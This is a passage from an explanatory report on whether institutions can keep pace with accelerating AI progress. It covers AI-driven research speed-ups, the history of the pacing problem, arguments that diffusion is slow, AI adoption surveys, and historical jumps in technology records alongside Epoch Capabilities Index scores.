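The strength of this feedback could also change. Davidson now thinks the link from better models to more research labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in useful labour. He is also much more confident that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

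His remaining doubt is mostly about chips. He has seen economists endorse the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel almost all the benefit of extra labour. A doubling of the pace rules that out, but a shortage could still limit the benefit later. Under Tadepalli's formula, with research compute fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour, and raising it eightfold takes 44 times. Extra labour also cannot find methods that work only at large scale until the company has more chips.

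Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's part in the acceleration still has to explain it. Some of the recent gains came because progress had become easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work well, so the same amount of research produced more improvement. That also strengthens the loop, because the next round of research will produce more too. So nostalgebraist's explanation would weaken the claim that AI is already doing much of the work, but it would count less against an eventual explosion than it first seems to.

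Anthropic's pace of progress in 2027 should help show which view is right. If it stays near twice the old rate while chips and staff keep growing as before, each AI-driven improvement is probably leading to a smaller one. If it reaches three or four times the old rate without a matching rise in research compute, Naam's estimate will be hard to defend. Outsiders can distinguish the two cases only if Anthropic publishes how much compute its researchers use.

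## The argument that AI progress outruns institutions

If AI research has sped up at the leading companies, legislatures, courts, schools and firms have less time to respond to each new model. The argument that they will respond too slowly is older than AI. The sociologist William Ogburn made it about industrial machinery in 1922, the historian of science David Collingridge about technology in general in 1980, and the law professor Gary Marchant about fields such as nanotechnology and genetics in 2011. Each explained the delay differently, and people who write about AI often mix the three explanations.

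### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

Ogburn separated material things, such as factories and tools, from the laws, customs and beliefs that help people live with them. When material things change, the laws and customs usually change later, a delay he called cultural lag.

Ogburn's most detailed example is industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. This worked fairly well on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few. As industry grew, employers could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had a careless workmate. Ogburn judged that the country needed compensation laws, which pay injured workers without a lawsuit, by sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states did not have them until about 1915, so he put the lag at roughly half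 a century. Applying later accident rates to the workforce of 1870 to 1910, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in that period. Earlier laws would have prevented only some of these deaths.

Germany had such a system by 1884, so Americans had a model to copy. Ogburn blamed the delay on state legislatures, most of which met only every two years, and on the fact that workers suffered the injuries while society as a whole had to change the law. He also warned that a proposed reform does not prove a lag, since the reform may be a bad idea.

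Collingridge described a problem that even a fast government would face. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his best-known sentence, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could predict air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. By the time people knew about the harm, cars were hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it widely and build their economic and social lives around it, which also makes it hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, apply his work to current debates about who is accountable for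 innovation.

The argument is now called the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In his chapter, Marchant argues that lawmakers write rules as if technology and science stood still. In 1990, for example, the US Congress tied its rules for areas with too much ozone to the air-quality standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the rules no longer made sense.

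Marchant also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. One of his examples is a 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996. The outdated law was too strict, so a lag does not always mean too little regulation.

These cases show that long delays happen, but they are weaker evidence that delays are growing. Marchant calls some of his examples anecdotal and notes that scholars dispute how far US rulemaking has slowed. He cites figures such as the number of patents and the cost of reading DNA to show that technology is accelerating, but these figures do not measure how many new rules a society needs.

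### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities change substantially within months.
2. Institutions need years to notice a change, deliberate, decide and enforce.
3. Serious harm can occur in the gap.
4. The gap widens if AI progress accelerates.

If all four are true, institutions will deal with some serious harms too late, and with more of them if progress speeds up.

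The first two premises are mostly empirical. Researchers can measure how fast models improve and how long a statute takes to pass, though they have to judge which improvements are substantial. The second premise is truer of some institutions than of others. A school can change its homework policy in a week, while governments may take a decade to agree on a treaty.

The third premise is partly a judgement, because people disagree about which harms are serious enough to justify faster lawmaking. Some harm has already occurred. According to Daily Maverick, a South African news site, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that AI agents assisted intrusions against organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. But breaking into computers was already a crime, so a new law against it would not have solved the problem. Many of the weaknesses that attackers exploited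 were already known, and fixing them sooner would have helped more.

The fourth premise is true by arithmetic if institutions keep responding at the same speed. Whether progress will keep accelerating is an empirical question, and METR's estimate that the pace has doubled covers only Anthropic.

The argument also tacitly assumes that new capabilities need new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, calls the belief that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". A law against fraud, for example, applies whether the fraudster uses AI or the telephone. The objection is weaker when an old rule depends on something that is no longer true. Under the law of negligence, courts looked for the individual at fault, which was reasonable when a neighbour's loose bull gored someone. This approach suited factory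 accidents badly, because many resulted from the nature of the work.

### How far AI moves while lawmakers write a rule

Suppose a rule takes 36 months to go from first proposal to enforcement. If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/d) in that time. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold before the rule applied. If it doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold.

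| Months from proposal to enforcement | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3× | 8× |
| 24 | 11× | 64× |
| 36 | 35× | 512× |
| 60 | 380× | about 33,000× |

The longer delays in the table are realistic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes an international standard for managing AI risk that took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, called that far too long. The growth figures are less certain because they assume that doubling continues at the same pace for years.

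A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can handle does not make a lawmaker's problem 512 times larger. A model that starts with one-hour tasks would reach 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. That is a large change, but it takes nine doublings, which appear as nine equal steps on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model would also still fail half of all 13-week tasks.

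The size of the legal problem depends on whether longer tasks make a rule unworkable. A fraud that takes an AI system ten weeks breaks the same law as one that takes ten minutes. But a rule that requires a person to check an AI system's work may be practical for a one-hour job and useless for a three-month project that nobody has time to review. The problem can therefore stay small through several doublings of task length and then grow suddenly.

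The most important question is whether the rule takes effect before a dangerous ability appears. Suppose the rule takes effect in 36 months, a harmful project takes a skilled person 200 hours, and current models can handle one-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, they would reach 200 hours after about 53 months, well after the rule took effect. If it doubles every four months, they would get there after about 31 months, five months before the rule. If the project took only 20 hours, the rule would be late at either rate. So institutions can be too slow even if progress does not accelerate.

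### Why institutions take years

Some delays protect people. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan's article for actuaries, describes a "planned and constructive lag", in which regulators wait until they understand a technology and can balance safety against innovation. A regulator who acts as soon as a technology appears may waste the effort if it fails, or write a rule that fits it badly. Hearings let the people affected point out mistakes, and appeals let courts correct officials. Courts follow earlier decisions so that people can predict what the law will require.

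US agencies can skip some of these steps for minor rules. In a procedure called direct final rulemaking, an agency publishes a finished rule without first asking for comments, but it must withdraw the rule if anyone objects. A rule that seriously restricted AI companies would almost certainly draw objections, so this procedure is unlikely to speed up that kind of regulation.

Other delays protect nobody except those who profit from them. When a technology falls between several regulators, they may spend months working out who is responsible for it. Legislators may ignore a problem until a disaster puts it in the news, or agree that a statute is out of date but not on how to replace it. Some companies also benefit from delay. Margan describes a strategy known as "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. A company enters a market where the law is unclear or hostile, wins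 many users before regulators act, and then relies on those users to lobby for friendlier rules.

Many delays belong partly to both groups. US agencies must produce extensive analysis before issuing a rule, which discourages arbitrary decisions but also gives opponents more to challenge in court. Speeding up a process can have drawbacks even when the delay has done obvious harm. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, the category that includes ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) therefore supported letting the Commission change the list of high-risk uses without a new law. It conceded that this might weaken democratic legitimacy, although the European Parliament or the Council could still object to a change.

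A government could remove the delays that protect nobody. But if proper consultation and review still took a year, then according to the table above, the time horizon would grow between threefold and eightfold in that time.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Regulators also face what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early on weak evidence, its rules may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if it waits for strong evidence, a serious risk may arrive before society has prepared for it.

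The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but waiting is dangerous for a different reason. Collingridge feared that people would come to depend on a technology before they understood it. A model that few people use can still pose the evidence dilemma if it can do serious damage.

Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse because evidence about AI goes out of date. During a 12-month study of one model, the time horizon of the leading models will grow about threefold if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The study may still be useful, since a weakness in one model often appears in the next. But a finding that a model could not do something dangerous may not hold for its successors.

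A government facing this dilemma still has to decide which mistake to risk. An unnecessary reporting requirement costs money but can be repealed, while an unnecessary ban could deny patients a useful treatment for years. How much of a burden to accept depends on how likely the harm is and whether anyone could undo it, and people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much is acceptable.

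### Recent versions of the argument

People who now make this argument do not all mean the same thing by it. One version is Marchant's pacing problem applied to AI. ITU quotes Lan Xue of Tsinghua University as saying that technology moves very fast while governance moves "much slower", and that this is probably the greatest challenge for effective governance.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom ITU also quotes, says AI capabilities grow exponentially or faster, while progress in AI safety is "linear at best, if not constant". If he is right, faster legislation would help only a little, because lawmakers cannot require safety methods that nobody has invented. But progress in safety has no agreed measure that could be compared with the time horizon, and the contrast between exponential and linear growth depends partly on the chosen scale. His claim is best read as an expert's judgement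 that safety is falling behind.

In November 2026 an AI researcher argued in Daily Maverick that countries should start building institutions for AI now. The writer thinks AI could perform a substantial share of economically valuable mental work within five to ten years, perhaps sooner, and asks why so many plans seem to be made as if we have decades. Countries need research capacity and experts who can test advanced systems independently, and both take years to build. The article relies partly on METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's forecast, so it is not independent support for either. The writer accepts that the faster forecasts may be wrong and that nobody has yet seen a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. Countries still have reason to start now, because if experts take eight years to train and may be needed in five, a country that waits for certainty will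 not have them in time.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer makes the broadest claim, warning in a GZERO Media video that governments, corporations, schools and families are all struggling to keep pace with AI. He asks how far people want to integrate AI into themselves, and how a society that ties money and status to work would change if AI did the work. No law or deadline would settle these questions, so it is hard to say how far behind institutions are or when they would catch up.

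### Whether institutions have to be static

The argument requires only that institutions change more slowly than AI. People sometimes describe the problem as fast technology meeting static institutions, but that version is easy to refute because institutions change all the time. Marchant uses "static" more narrowly, for laws written as if technology would stay the same.

In Ogburn's example, American states changed the law of accidents before 1910, but not enough to deal with the accidents. Alabama modified its law in 1885, six other states passed laws on the same British model, and twenty limited or abolished the workmate defence for railway companies. Yet in the first decade of the twentieth century, after New York had passed its own liability law, insurers there reported paying only about one in eight of the injured workers in their records.

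An institution can speed up and still fall further behind. Suppose a regulator cuts the time it takes to make a rule from 36 months to 27, while the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four. The horizon would then grow about 108-fold before a rule takes effect, up from 35-fold. To keep that growth at 35-fold, the regulator would have to finish in under 21 months. If the doubling time had stayed at seven months, the faster rulemaking would have cut the growth to about 14-fold.

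To defeat the argument, a critic would have to show that institutions are speeding up at least as much as AI is, that existing rules already cover most of the new harms, or that slow adoption will delay those harms long enough for institutions to respond. An example of a government that acted quickly on AI isn't enough.

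## The view that institutions have time to adapt

People who think institutions can keep up mostly accept that AI models are improving quickly, but doubt that society has to change at the same speed. They say a new model does little until people reorganise their work around it, which takes years. Some add that existing law covers most of what people do with AI, or that waiting protects the public from badly designed rules. Each of these arguments holds for only some harms.

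### From a new method to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, gave the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did. They think people will be able to steer AI as it spreads.

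They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require firms, customs and laws to change. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, give an example from programming. Language models made AI code editors possible, which some people now use to build simple apps. The last stage, diffusion, would be software tailored closely to each person.

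Each stage has its own causes of delay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but developing them took over two decades because their developers could not let them crash thousands of times. Inside firms, much of the knowledge an AI system would need exists only in employees' heads. Public bodies can take longer still. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

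Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe a program from the medical software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals careful about the next product, though this one reached patients before anyone caught the fault.

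If invention is only one of several stages, speeding it up shortens the whole process less than people expect. Suppose a method takes two years to invent, and firms take another twelve to build products and reorganise around them. Doubling the pace of invention would cut the total from 14 years to 13. The reduction could be larger, because better AI might also help people build products and redesign their work.

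### What electrification required

The main precedent is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David compared to computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had been just as slow. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to the summary in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

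The delay was due in good part to how factories were built. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran every machine from one huge engine through drive belts that all moved at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work. This required new buildings, new training and more independence for workers, and owners whose steam engines still worked had little reason to hurry.

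Critics of the comparison argue that electrification and computerisation have little in common. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* answers them with further historical evidence. Unlike electrification, though, AI does not require anyone to wire a building. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They offer this as evidence of slow adoption, but ChatGPT was less than two years old, and electric motors took almost two decades to reach a share of just under 5%. The measures differ, because AI does not do all the work in an hour when someone uses it. Still, electrification is a better guide to how long firms take to reorganise than to how soon people start using AI.

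### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from under a fifth to over three quarters, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, and it now asks about use in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results with a survey of individuals and another of business executives. The table adds later figures from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and earlier ones from the Economic Innovation Group.

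| Who answered | What they reported | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Use in producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% of firms |
| Firms | Use in any business function | May 2026 | 19.8% of firms |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Individuals | Generative AI at work daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% of workers |
| Individuals | Generative AI outside work | November 2025 | 50% of people |
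| Executives | Any use of AI by the firm | November 2025 | 78%, weighted by employment |

Firm size explains part of the difference. Fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers. If all of these firms and no others used AI, the share of firms using it would be below 1%, even though most workers would be at a firm that used it. In May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer.

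Firm size explains less of the gap than Allen suggests, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, and the share rose from 18% to only 32%. That is still far below 78%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Executives may count light use that a Census respondent would ignore, and they may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Similar caution applies to a survey of managers by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Long repeats a figure from this survey in *AI v. the Law*.

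Consumer figures look more dramatic because a person can open a chatbot without asking anyone or changing anything else. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor call this statistic misleading because curious people will try anything that gets enough attention. They note that the number had only doubled a year later. Growth then picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Their better point is that almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

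The release of GPT-5 complicates this argument. People used reasoning models far more once its router chose the model for them. They didn't have to learn a new habit, because OpenAI had changed the default. A company that already has hundreds of millions of users can avoid some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity.

Firms have adopted AI more steadily. The share reporting AI use on the Census survey's new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 19.8% in early May 2026. Half of American firms would use AI by late 2031 if the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or by mid-2029 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Poleg's dashboard, which tracks the same survey, still showed about a fifth of the smallest firms and just over a third of the largest using AI in August 2026.

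Institutions should look at different figures depending on whose behaviour affects them. A labour ministry worried about layoffs can learn most from how firms use AI and how many hours they use it. A school has much less time to adapt, because its pupils can use a chatbot for homework whether or not the school has adopted AI itself.

### Harms that need few users

Slow adoption gives little protection against a harm that needs only a few users. One criminal group could use AI to break into hospital computers even though four fifths of firms have never tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defences lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is advertising or stealing passwords, so restrictions on the model will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who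 wrote the message. Defenders can also use AI, as Google does to find faults in open-source software.

Their own account of diffusion weakens this reply. If organisations take years to adopt new tools, small hospitals will take years to adopt better defences, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't. Defences spread faster when a few companies can act for everyone. When Google finds a fault in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can fix it once and send the correction to millions of computers. The essay also proposes guarding against biological weapons mainly by screening purchases of the materials, which requires action from suppliers rather than from every possible victim. Where each organisation must protect itself, institutions have less time to adapt than the adoption figures suggest.

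AI companies are a second exception, because they use their newest models before anyone else can. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were already working with some of the unreleased models that METR studied. A serious accident or theft at one of these companies could happen before banks and hospitals reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI that improves itself to lead to superintelligence, since better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

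The argument is strongest for harms that occur only when AI is widely used, such as mass layoffs in an occupation. So far these have been limited. Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to automation. If AI starts to replace people in such jobs, governments will probably see it in surveys before it reaches most workplaces.

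Institutions may still fail to use the time they have. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at Chicago and former governor of India's central bank, wrote in a 2026 column in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly. His own bank has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a money transfer. But he thinks society is unprepared for a large-scale rollout, because few governments have adopted policies such as tax credits for training employees. He also expects adoption to speed up, because AI companies have spent so much on computation that they need revenue soon. Anthropic, for example, has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside other firms. Rajan would slow the construction of data centres to give regulators time, so he doesn't think slow adoption alone will give them enough.

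### General law and the law of the horse

Even a harm that arrives early may not need a new statute. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the US federal judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) made the classic case against writing special law for each technology. Many court cases involve horse sales, kicks, races and veterinary care, but Easterbrook argued that a student would understand them better by studying contracts, property and torts (the law of civil wrongs) than by taking a course on horses. He recommended getting the general law right and then applying it to the internet. He distrusted lawyers' predictions about technology, including his own, and expected what he knew about computers to be out of date within five years.

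Existing rules also apply to many uses of AI besides fraud. For example, an airline that installs an AI system still has to meet aircraft safety standards.

General law can also be slow, because relying on old rules avoids the wait for a legislature but may leave people waiting for the courts. Easterbrook himself complained that American courts still had not settled how far researchers may photocopy articles under "fair use", the rule that allows some copying without permission. Thirty years later, Long lists among the open questions whether the same rule lets companies collect online material to train AI. The Supreme Court has yet to decide this.

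The law professor Lawrence Lessig gave the best-known answer to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig showed that old rules often depend on physical facts that no longer hold. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell pornography to a child because the customer is visibly a child, and few children could disguise their age. A website in 1999 had no easy way to tell how old a visitor was. Similarly, a shopper would notice an employee who followed them around taking notes, but would not notice software doing the same online.

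Lessig argues that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture, his term for how the physical world or a computer system works. On the internet, the architecture is code. People write code, so a government can require them to change it. Lawmakers can therefore write a new rule to fit the technology or require changes to the technology so that the old rule works again.

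The same problem arises with AI. A bank that confirms payments by telephone relies on voices being hard to copy. Once software can copy them easily, fraud is still illegal, but the police may never find the caller. Requiring banks to use a second form of confirmation would help more than another law against fraud.

General law can also protect people unevenly. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026), a Lawfare essay, describes 2024 research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws required action only on copyright. Victims who owned the original photograph therefore had a remedy that others lacked.

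Courts also usually act after the harm is done, but the threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful, provided that victims can prove who was responsible and the company can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. Investigators can usually identify the cause of a car crash. The car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. General law therefore suits cases where a faulty AI product injures a known customer, but it offers much less protection against an anonymous attacker or a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

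### Whether delay prevents bad rules

Some people think slow lawmaking is an advantage. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first have to show that it would do serious harm. In his view, rules against imagined harms also prevent useful products, and voters don't notice the loss because those products never appear. Thierer credits light regulation in the 1990s with much of the success of American internet companies. He would deal with problems as they arise, through courts, existing consumer law and voluntary standards.

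Easterbrook had similarly written that legislative error is common, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward". He wanted lawmakers to define property rights clearly and let people bargain over them, because a private agreement is easier to correct than a statute. Long reports that some people also welcome delay because they fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

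Waiting for a failure before regulating has sometimes worked. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. They could write a sensible rule because they had seen the failure and the market had survived it. Waiting would be much less attractive for failures that kill people or are irreversible.

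Bargaining also has limits. An author and a publisher can negotiate over copying, but a hospital cannot negotiate in advance with an unknown attacker, and the subject of a deepfake has no contract with the person who made it. A lack of rules can also slow the innovation that Thierer wants to protect. Nagar and Eaves cite a European Commission survey in which firms named legal obstacles, such as uncertainty about liability, among the main barriers to adopting AI.

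The case for delay is also weaker when the harm has already happened, because lawmakers no longer have to guess. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, makes this point about *AI as Normal Technology*, and thinks the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on the present harms of generative AI, such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with much of this. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, but they call for rules on risky uses of AI and consider slow regulation a problem even if adoption doesn't speed up.

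### How institutions change what a technology does

Institutions influence AI's effects as well as react to them. Nagar and Eaves explain this with an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the fourteenth century the Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's people, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. It had opposite effects in Eastern and Western Europe because their institutions were slightly different. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger. Lords in Western Europe did not, and workers there gained power that eventually weakened feudalism.

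Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen differences between countries in a similar way. China passed rules on deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly, while American platforms kept following their copyright procedures. A government that does nothing is therefore still making a choice, because its old laws will govern how people use the new technology. The medieval example is little guide to how fast this happens, since the changes in it took generations.

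Nagar and Eaves think the time available depends on how fast AI improves and where it spreads. If capabilities grow slowly and reach many countries quickly, governments can adapt and copy one another's best ideas. If capabilities grow fast and stay concentrated in a few countries, institutions will diverge more, and many governments will have little experience of the systems they need to regulate. They recommend that governments collect better data on who uses AI and for what, so that governments can act where it is spreading first. The Census Bureau figures already help a little with this. In May 2026 about 34% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 14% of retailers, so bank regulators have less time to prepare than the national average of 20% implies.

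## Whether past model generations came by jumps or by steady gains

Slow adoption helps institutions only if they can roughly predict what the next models will be able to do, which is hard if capabilities improve in sudden jumps. The history of AI and of older technologies gives some idea of how often such jumps happen.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years looking for sudden leaps in other fields. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. For each new record, the researchers calculated how early it came:

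jump in years = (new record − last record) / past progress per year − years since the last record

In their example, a measure grows by 2 units a year until it reaches 600, then rises to 800 in the next five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

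| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
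| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends. But AI Impacts chose trends that people suspected of jumping, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. The post assumes that closer study would confirm a third of them as large and robust, which would make the share 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample, only 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps, and these accounted for about 14% of all progress.

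Two of the trends come from AI, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which most researchers regard as a breakthrough in image recognition, was also a smaller jump than that, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

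Other discoveries changed the rate of progress more than the level. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The size of a jump can also depend on which curve is used to extend the past trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for this.

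A technology can beat the previous record by a wide margin and still have little practical effect. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### The index from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers well over a hundred language models released since early 2023. Epoch AI builds it from many benchmarks because a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years. The table lists some of the models that held the record, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except the last, which comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150 to set the scale.

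| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
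| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | reported November 2026 | 174 | not given |

The record clearly rose faster after 2024 than before, but the date of the change depends on the method. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to data up to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. However, the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

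That is odd, because the first reasoning models, which most people credit with the change, appeared in September 2024. The method probably dates the change too early because it requires the lines to meet. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to other models, which gained 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in about February 2024, months before any reasoning model existed.

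Claude Fable 5.2 may be the start of another change, but one model isn't enough to establish a new trend. The reasoning line, fitted to models up to June 2026, predicts a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Its score of 174 is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, so the newest score may not be exactly comparable with the older ones.

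### The first reasoning models

The first reasoning models are the strongest candidate for a generation of language models that arrived by a jump. On 12 September 2024, o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points, 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set it. Even at the later pace of 15 points a year, the record would have risen by about 3.5 points in 84 days, and at 6 points a year, by about 1.5.

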